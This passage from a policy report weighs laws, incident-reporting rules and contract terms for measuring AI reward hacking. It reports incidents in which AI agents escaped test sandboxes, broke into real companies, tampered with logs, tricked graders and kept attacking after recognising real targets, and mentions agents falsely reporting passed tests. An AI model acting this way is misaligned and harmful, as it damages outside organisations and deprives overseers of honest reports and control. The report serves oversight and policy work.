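The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering reward hacking because it directly requires testing. The requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols, try to make them misbehave, and document the results. The European Commission can demand source code and model weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

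The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers propensities as well as capabilities, and lists "misalignment with human intent" among the propensities that can contribute to systemic risk. Reward hacking fits that description well, but the Code covers it only as a source of systemic risk, and developers choose the tests. They send detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office enforces the Act, not the Code. The Act's duties for these developers began on August 2, 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2, 2026.

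Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Parliament had not passed it by November 11, 2026, when Mills described it. The push for it came after an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal. Mills says neither Australia nor the EU has specified which test methods would be good enough.

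| Law | Who is covered | What the developer must test | What it publishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10²⁶ operations); most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, by its own methods | Framework; summary of assessments and results | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same | Same, with a more detailed framework; the state may add items | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
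| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same, with an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Same, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed over 10²⁵ operations) | Systemic risk, by standardised protocols and adversarial testing | Under the Code, a summary where needed to manage the risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

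The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be about $600 million. States would therefore have to rely heavily on publicity to enforce a duty, which is another reason to make the published figures easy to compare.

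The American definition of a frontier model also suits this duty poorly, because the threshold applies to each model and the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to cheating. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, had the highest reward hacking rate. If Google trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the state laws would not treat it as a frontier model, even though Google is a large developer. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts needless rules on fairly harmless models. That is a fair objection to extending a whole safety framework to small models, but it has less force against one inexpensive test. A reward hacking duty should cover every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases or uses widely inside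 the company.

### Publishing whatever tests a developer runs

The mildest version of the duty fits easily into the existing laws:

> A large frontier developer that measures how often a model engages in reward hacking shall publish the results and the conditions of each test when it deploys the model.

It needs no agency and no agreement on methods, and a developer that already reports rates in its system cards would have little to change. It also fits the general view of *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) report on the three state laws. AEI is a think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation, but the report calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

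The words "that measures" are a weakness because they give developers a reason not to test. The sentence also takes effect only at deployment, so it would not cover models that a developer does not release. Even developers that test in good faith would use different tasks, so nobody could compare their published rates. A legislature might still choose this version as a first step, but most of the additional information would come from companies that already provide some.

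### Requiring a minimum set of tests

A statute can remove the reward for not looking by setting a floor:

> A large frontier developer shall test each model, before deploying it and every three months while using it internally, on at least 600 different solvable tasks in each of programming, biology and cybersecurity. It shall publish the reward hacking rate for each field when it deploys a model, and report the rates for internal models to the agency in confidence.

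With 600 tasks, a developer that finds no hacks can claim a hacking rate below about 0.5%, provided its detector misses few hacks. Testing in the three fields prevents a good result in programming from hiding a bad one in biology. Developers already send the states summaries of internal risk every three months, so they could submit these reports at the same time.

This version fails if the developer chooses tasks that offer few ways to cheat. Two companies with models that behave alike could both comply, yet one could publish a reward hacking rate ten times the other's because it used tasks with planted loopholes and the other did not. It would help if the statute required developers to get some of their tasks from an outside evaluator. Biology has a more basic problem, since nobody has yet published a suitable set of 600 tasks. A legislature would have to delay the biology part of the duty,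 perhaps by a year, and pay someone to write the tasks.

Numbers written into a statute also become outdated. A requirement to test models on six hundred short tasks may be reasonable now but pointless once models work for weeks on a single project.

### Following an agency's methods

Delegating the details to an agency makes them easier to change:

> A large frontier developer shall test each model by the methods that the agency prescribes and publish the results in the form that the agency prescribes. The agency shall review its methods at least once a year.

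Americans for Responsible Innovation supports this kind of delegation. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards and enforce them, and criticises SB 53 as hard to update. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists that power among the provisions its supporters gave up to address opposition.

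The politics of AI regulation may be shifting. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed that California adopt baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, and an emergency power to shut AI systems down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A reward hacking test could be one of the baseline standards.

An agency needs people who can design such a test. New York has put its office inside a department that supervises banks and insurers. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the federal government budget at least $84 million a year for CAISI. An agency must also be independent. Mills cites an Associated Press report that staff at the federal testing body had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An agency that could quietly choose easier tasks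 for a favoured company would be worse than no agency, because its approval would carry official weight.

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, but a hidden task is useless once published. The statute should require the agency to make formal rules about the kinds of task, the number of runs and the judging standard, but let it choose the individual tasks in private. The agency should publish each batch of tasks after retiring it.

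### Meeting a limit before release

The strictest version makes the rate a condition of selling the model:

> A large frontier developer shall not deploy a model unless the 95% confidence interval for its reward hacking rate, measured by the agency's methods, is entirely below 5%.

Only this version directly requires a developer to reduce cheating. It would also protect customers who never read a system card. But a 5% limit means little unless it is tied to a particular benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both under 5% on Gray Swan's benchmark but well over it in peralice's tests, so the choice of benchmark would decide whether Anthropic could sell either model.

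Chance would also affect the result. A model with a true rate of 4% would typically produce 24 hacks in 600 attempts, and the interval around that result reaches about 5.9%, so the model would fail even though it met the standard. Its developer would need about 1,800 attempts to have even a 50% chance of passing. This might usefully encourage developers to test more, but it would also encourage them to repeat the test until they got a lucky result, unless the statute counted every attempt.

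A limit would put the most pressure on developers to train for the test, and a ban on release would not stop a company from using a failed model internally. New York's experience suggests that a limit would also be hard to pass. According to ARI, the version of the RAISE Act the legislature first approved required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended Act has no such provision.

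For now, the best statute would combine the minimum set with the agency's methods. The legislature would fix what should not change, such as the duty to test, the fields covered and the items in the report, and the agency would choose the tasks and revise the number of runs. If the agency missed its deadline, the statutory minimum would apply. A limit on the rate of reward hacking makes sense only after a few years of comparable results, when regulators know which differences in the rate correspond to differences in harm.

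The new duty belongs in the existing frontier AI laws because some of their enforcement provisions would then apply to it. SB 53, for example, protects safety employees who report violations of the law. But its ban on false statements would need an amendment, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework. A developer could publish a misleading reward hacking rate without clearly violating the ban.

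### Immature measurement and cost

Some of the people who shaped California's law have doubts about the science. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing a stricter bill, refers to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

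Both reports nevertheless favour rules that produce evidence. Under SB 53, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. They also want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. A duty to publish rates with their error margins fits this approach, since other researchers can criticise and improve a bad measurement if they can see its methods. The immaturity of the science is a much better argument against requiring models to meet a limit before release, because a measurement error would then keep a sound model off the market or let a bad one through.

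People who want lighter rules usually worry about cost. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls for "light-touch" regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. By that standard, a minimum test costs little to run. A developer that ran 600 tasks in each of three fields, once with no warning against cheating and once with a general warning, would make 3,600 attempts. At about $1.12 per run, the price in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, these would cost roughly $4,000. If longer tasks cost a hundred times as much, the total would be about $400,000, or 0.08% of revenue for the smallest company that the duty covers.

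Reviewers' labour would add to this. If the detector flagged 6% of attempts, they would have 216 transcripts to read, or about 108 hours of work at half an hour each. Writing new tasks would probably cost more than either, especially in biology, where the work needs specialists. States could divide that cost among developers. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, New York will charge each large developer a proportional share of the cost of running it, and the state could pay for shared tasks in the same way.

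In another AEI publication, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) objects that frontier developers cannot and should not manage the risks of AI alone, and that regulating the industries that use it matters just as much. This is right about hospitals and power companies, which know their own hazards better than a developer does. But a drug regulator cannot measure how a model behaved in training, or test a model that its developer keeps in-house. Sector regulators would be among the main users of the published rates.

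### Trade secrets

All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The same clause would protect some information about reward hacking that should stay private. A detailed description of how a model broke out of a test environment could help an attacker, and a description of the training tasks could help a competitor.

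A competitor could learn almost nothing about how to build a model from the reward hacking rate, the number of attempts and the rule for judging them. A developer with a bad result would still be tempted to call these secret, so the statute should list them as items that no developer may redact. It should let developers withhold the tasks and transcripts from the public but not from an auditor. Illinois has a workable model for auditor access, in which auditors see unredacted material but may have to read it on the developer's premises without taking copies.

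### State laws and federal pre-emption

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws already conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois Act as part of an "emerging patchwork". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common model emerging across the states. So far, the text of the laws better supports the second view. All three use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly identical lists of what a framework must contain. The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

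A reward hacking duty could spoil this if states required different tests. If California required tests with planted loopholes, New York required impossible tasks and Illinois required hidden tests, developers would run three sets of tests and publish three rates, which the press would confuse. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that states harmonise their rules to reduce the burden, and the states could do so by accepting one another's reports. For instance, New York could set the method by regulation, and the other two could treat a report that met it as sufficient.

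The federal government is a bigger threat to a state duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears overregulation. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override, for three years after it passed, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Londono points out that the president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto any federal bill.

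The draft would not necessarily leave a gap. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that it would require an independent third-party assessment, which is more than California or New York demands. A federal duty to measure reward hacking would also be better than three state duties, since it would produce one set of figures and could draw on CAISI's experience with cheating in its own evaluations. Supporters should try to get the duty into the federal draft while the states go ahead. A state duty to publish results for released models might survive the override more easily than a duty to test during training, which more obviously regulates development. Its survival would depend on the final wording, and a duty limited to released models would lose the early warning that testing during training provides.

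### Competition with China and between firms

Federal policymakers who worry about overregulation often fear that rules might slow American developers while Chinese ones catch up. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead, partly to gain time to manage the risks of automated research, and it holds that new policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. But it also asks Congress to pass a law requiring companies to be transparent about how they manage those risks, so it evidently does not regard disclosure as a serious handicap.

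A few thousand test runs would delay a model's release only slightly, since developers could do them alongside their other pre-release checks, whereas a limit could delay it for months. The duty would also apply to some foreign companies, because the RAISE Act covers any model that operates in New York, wherever its developer is based. A large Chinese company with a model above the computing threshold would have to file the same report. Enforcement would be difficult if the company had no assets in the state or published its model's weights for others to run. Some capable Chinese models may also fall below the threshold. The duty would therefore burden American companies somewhat more, but the burden is small enough that the difference is unlikely to affect who leads.

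The last objection is that safety rules protect the large firms that can afford to comply with them. The Institute for Progress warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that people could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. California's legislature responded to a related worry about smaller firms by raising the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million. A start-up below that threshold would not have to file a reward hacking report under the wording above.

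The danger is greater among the companies above the line. A limit of 5% on Gray Swan's benchmark would have kept Google's Gemini 4 Neon off the market while OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their latest models. Whoever chose the benchmark would have great influence over competition, and the people with the expertise to choose it often have ties to the industry. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that receives developers' reports under SB 53. The report discloses these moves, which are not improper, but they show how small the pool of experts is. An agency that sets test methods should publish its advisers' interests and exclude anyone employed by a covered developer from choosing the tasks.

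## Requiring reports of reward hacking incidents

A published reward hacking rate measures how often a model cheats on tasks chosen in advance. It lets buyers and regulators compare models, but it doesn't cover cheating that nobody thought to test for. An incident report describes what the model did in a single event, how the developer found out and whom it affected. Incident reports are a poor basis for comparing models, because a developer with ten incidents may have run more attempts, or searched them more carefully, than a developer with two.

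The events of July 2026 show why a legislature may want both reward hacking rates and incident reports. Legislators could not have learned from a rate that OpenAI's agents had built a message board, or from a report about the message board how often those agents cheated. The state laws on frontier AI already require some incident reports, but their definition of a reportable incident leaves out almost all reward hacking.

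### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The New York State Legislature's text lists four categories:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, causing death or bodily injury.
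- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Every category except deception requires actual harm. In California, this requirement was partly a concession made during the legislative process. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists an amendment that narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The drawback is that an agency that hears about a loss of control only after somebody is hurt will learn little beyond what it could have read in the news.

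Nobody has reported that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone or came close to causing $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The developer has to report the incident only if it meets all three of that category's conditions.

The model must have deceived its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the agents had done so. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information, but they might only have been using every available means, and nobody had yet published evidence that they hid what they were doing. In August, Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, published such evidence, describing the agents' attempts to trick the scorer and tamper with logs. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were deceiving a grader, which is not obviously one of its "controls or monitoring". That argument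 is weaker for the logs, since a record of an agent's actions is a basic monitoring tool.

The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The incident probably meets this condition, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on specified software inside a sandbox, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

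The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts in the legal definition of catastrophic risk. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capability also raise the possible damage, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The law also gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer that already knew how capable its model was could argue that the incident showed nothing new.

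On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow's view does not bind a court, and he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports. His view still leaves developers with little reason to report similar incidents.

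The definition also requires a developer to decide whether its model deceived it, and how far the risk has risen, before it owes the state a report. An investigation prompted by the report should answer those questions.

### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, according to the text of SB 53 published by CounselStack. New York will give a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under both laws, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

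OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach to its own agents on July 20. If the incident had qualified, a report would have been due in California by August 4 and, if New York's law had been in force, in New York by July 23. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure. The event that starts the reporting period matters more than the period's length. If the period starts at discovery, developers have a reason to investigate slowly. New York's "reasonable belief" test makes delay harder to justify.

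The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item confirms that the reporting duty extends to unreleased models. The harm conditions, more than any exemption for internal models, exclude most internal incidents.

Both laws also exempt reports to the state from public-records requests. The public gets only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. If a developer's model attacks a company, neither law's reporting section requires the developer to tell that company.

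### How three companies' incidents came to light

No law required OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to disclose anything about models that had broken into other organisations' systems, so each company decided what to reveal.

Hugging Face discovered the breach itself and announced it before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI then released its account in stages. In late July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with an OpenAI update of seven bullet points. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on August 5 and published a 37-page technical report on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

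OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began its search on July 23, identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

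In each case, a Claude model was supposed to find a flag in a simulated network, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

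Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access. The incidents still count as reward hacking under a definition based on the evaluator's intent, since nobody intended the models to look for flags on real companies' servers. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "surely not the intended solution", but later concluded that it was in a simulation.

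Meta's incident became public through the news site The Information (Osmonbekov, 2026). A Meta spokesperson confirmed it on August 5 in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company whose environments were also involved in Anthropic's incidents. According to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, The Information's sources said that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

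| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public word of the breach | Hugging Face | Anthropic | The Information |
| How the developer found it | Investigation after the victim's announcement | Search of 141,006 test runs | Not stated |
| From finding it to a public statement | 1 day | 6 days | Not stated |
| Victim named | Yes | No | No |
| Detail published | Long technical report, after five weeks | Account of each incident, with most transcripts withheld to protect victims | Short statement |

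Two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company to request missing details: a timeline, the date Meta notified the victim, any notice to a federal agency and any earlier incidents. She also asked whether the task was solvable and whether Meta had told the model not to circumvent the rules. The last two questions are especially useful for understanding reward hacking, and neither state's report form includes them.

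Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. Anthropic's account gave critics far more material than Meta's did. Requiring a minimum level of disclosure would reduce the advantage of saying little.

### Changing what developers must report

Two bills in Congress would lower the harm threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, keeps the states' four categories but removes the harm condition from weight theft and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers would then require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report instead of the 15 days in an earlier draft. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify as a loss of control, but the bill does not define that term, so a developer could argue that it never lost control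 of a model it could switch off.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) avoids this difficulty by listing behaviours. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, about two weeks before the attack. Developers of models designated by the Secretary of Commerce would have seven days to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. The bill exempts behaviour during a test only if the test was designed to elicit it and it does not indicate how the model would behave in deployment. The bill also covers near misses, in which only luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm.

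If this bill had been in force, OpenAI might have owed a report in early June, more than a month before the attack, because its staff had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. But the bill is too broad. Read literally, "deceive evaluators or operators" covers a coding agent that falsely says its tests passed, which happens far too often for anyone to report each case.

A lighter alternative is to make reporting voluntary. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. This could produce common definitions, but companies could still disclose as little as Meta did.

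Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, focus on internal deployment in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. They propose standard protocols for incidents involving internal models, specifying what a report must contain, who receives it and when. They also want a common format for reporting the risks of internal models, and more capacity in federal and state agencies to check the reports they receive. One of their suggested questions for Congress is how often OpenAI's models try to "complete tasks by unintended means", including outside cybersecurity tests. The answer would amount to a reward hacking rate, which the required testing would routinely produce.

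Developers can report much of this information with less work by adding incidents to the quarterly summaries of internal risk that the states already require. Engineers would then not have to write a full report in the middle of an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice for urgent cases, followed by a thorough report once the developer has the problem under control. They would also let developers aggregate and anonymise some reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding its own problems.

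Confidentiality makes developers more willing to report candidly, but it can go too far. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, although a victim could still sue using information from other sources. The bill would also stop any government from using reported information to regulate that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or to address a risk to national security or public safety. An agency that learned of a new way of cheating might therefore be unable to add it to the developer's required tests. A better rule would keep the report out of lawsuits but let the agency use it to update those tests.

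### Three tiers of reporting

The strongest practical objection to requiring incident reports is that reward hacking is too common. If a developer runs a million agent attempts in a quarter and 3% involve reward hacking, a duty to report each one would produce 30,000 reports, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. The form of the report should therefore match the seriousness of the incident.

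| Event | Example | What the developer reports | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cheating | Claude 3.7 hard-codes the answers to a test | The reward hacking rate | With its other test results |
| Evasion of a stated restriction | An agent opens files it was told not to read, or alters its logs | Number of cases by type, number of runs searched, and an account of the worst cases, in confidence | Every three months |
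| Effect on outsiders | An agent breaks into another company's systems | A short notice to the agency and the victim, then a full report | Within 72 hours, then within 30 days |

If one hack in 100 evaded a stated restriction, the developer in this example would count 300 cases each quarter and describe perhaps ten. Urgent notices would probably be rare, since Anthropic searched its transcripts more widely and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents it already knew about.

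A developer's duty to send an urgent notice should depend on what happened to the outsider, regardless of the model's intent or instructions. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, so a rule that covered only cases where a model broke a restriction could have missed all three. The definition of an outsider should include a partner that relies on a falsified result in work where failure could do serious harm.

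Developers could report fewer incidents each quarter by giving their models fewer restrictions. To prevent this, the agency should publish a short list of restrictions that apply to every run, such as bans on altering logs, interfering with the grader and leaving the test environment.

Quarterly reports would also have been too slow for the warning signs at OpenAI. A report covering April to June would have reached the agency in July at the earliest, around the time of the attack. A developer should therefore have to send a notice within 72 hours when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed environment to the internet, even if no outside effects are known, because the developer cannot yet know whom the model has reached. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to send a notice within days of what its staff saw in May. The notice might not have prevented the attack, but someone with authority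 would have had to read and sign it.

The boundaries between the tiers will need to move as agencies learn which events matter. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of incident to become less important to report once people understand them, and recommend a narrow rulemaking power to make such changes. New York's office can already make rules. The reporting section of California's law lets the emergency office accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but gives it no power to change what counts as an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, so an amendment may face less industry resistance than SB 53 did.

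## Writing testing and guidance into contracts

Buyers can ask for a reward hacking rate, and for guidance on a model's known failures, in their next contract, without waiting for a legislature. A contract can also contain terms that would be unwise in a statute, such as a limit on the reward hacking rate. A statutory limit could keep a sound model off the whole market, whereas the developer loses only one sale if a vaccine maker sets the wrong limit for its own tasks. The two sides can also agree on who pays if the model cheats, which the state laws on frontier AI do not settle.

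However, a contract binds only its parties, and the patients who take a drug or the households that lose power are not among them. A partner's contract also would not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Contract terms also depend on bargaining power, and even the largest buyers do not always get the terms they want. The US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let defence agencies use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. That dispute was about permitted uses, not testing, but a university laboratory that accepts a developer's terms online has far less bargaining power than the Defense Department.

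### Government purchasing

Federal agencies are in the best position to ask for tests, and two research groups have proposed how they should do it. In October 2025, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommended that defence and intelligence agencies test models for eight kinds of behaviour, including reward hacking, sabotage and disabling oversight. Agencies would first decide what failure rates they could accept, then test a model in a controlled environment, and then test it in realistic conditions, starting with low-stakes work.

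Until the government writes new guidance, Apollo Research wants agencies to put these failure rates into prototype agreements. Agencies can make such agreements under "other transaction" authority, which exempts the agreements from most procurement rules. This is a good place for a test because the developer has a lot to gain by passing. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without another competition. Apollo does not suggest an acceptable rate. It conducts this kind of test itself, so it would benefit if agencies required more of them.

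In March 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made broader recommendations in *Off Target*, which argues that the government needs its own capacity to evaluate models so that it does not rely solely on developers' claims. It recommends test environments that closely imitate military systems, and exercises in which a red team plays the part of a model working against its operators. It also recommends that developers use cryptographic methods to prove claims about how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Agencies doing sensitive work should consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one company's model can check another's, although two models can still make the same mistake. A second supplier would also improve an agency's bargaining position.

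CNAS warns that if agencies penalise cheating that appears in a model's chain of thought, developers may train the model to hide it. A contract should therefore base consequences on what the model did and treat its written reasoning as evidence.

Three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, give the agencies some of the tools for this. The most important is Section 1533. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team led by the Defense Department's chief AI officer has until June 1, 2027, to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. It must also set out how the department can use other agencies' assessments, so CAISI could measure a model's reward hacking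 rate once and the department could use the result.

The department must assess all its "major" AI systems under the framework by January 1, 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is connected to an information system whose failure would be serious. An AI system used only by a biodefence team of 40 people would not meet that definition, even if the team's work were more dangerous than that of 5,000 office staff. The department's guidelines for evaluating future models could still cover the team's system. Section 1533 does not mention reward hacking, so the chief AI officer's team will decide whether the framework measures it.

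According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the section creates a steering committee to develop policy on evaluating and adopting systems more advanced than any that exist today. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The section does not require any test or contract term.

Under section 6603, the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must set testing standards "in proportion to risk" that cover safety and trustworthiness, among other qualities. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* sets no deadline and does not require an agency to test a model before buying it. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires model contract terms for these agencies, but those terms deal with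 data rights and competition. It also requires each agency to track the safety and trustworthiness of the AI it buys, and an agency could reasonably add a reward hacking clause to its contracts to help it do so.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in May, has a section on improving AI policies, standards and guidance. Congress could use this and other bills for fiscal year 2027 to name reward hacking among the behaviours that agencies must test for.

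Civilian agencies already have a new clause for AI purchases, written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through. The first draft, issued in March 2026, would have overridden sellers' own commercial terms, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *AI for Government* (2026). After companies objected, GSA issued a narrower draft in June that focused on protecting government data in large language models. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause took effect on October 19.

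The clause is mainly about data, but the blogger Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that it also combines notice of a model change, access to the replacement model, and testing by the buyer. An agency could include measures of reward hacking in those tests.

GSA's June draft also partly addressed the problem that contracts bind only the parties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that its duties "flow down" the supply chain. If an agency hires a contractor that uses another company's model, the contractor has to put the same duties into its agreement with that company. This fails when a contractor downloads a model that anyone may use, because the contractor may have no agreement with the developer. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, called the flow-down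 duties unworkable for developers of such models (PSC, 2026).

### What private partners are offered now

Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good example of a high-consequence partnership, because the company grants it only to organisations it has vetted. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one application route for life scientists and another for security teams. *Cyber Verification Program* divides the security route into three tiers, from ordinary defence to attacking critical systems with the owner's permission. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls.

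These checks protect the public from customers who might misuse the model, but they do little to protect customers from reward hacking. The main terms come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Service Specific Terms*.

| Subject | What the published terms say |
|---|---|
| Checking the work | The customer decides whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it |
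| Quality | Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate or complete |
| Losses | Each side's liability stops at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses |
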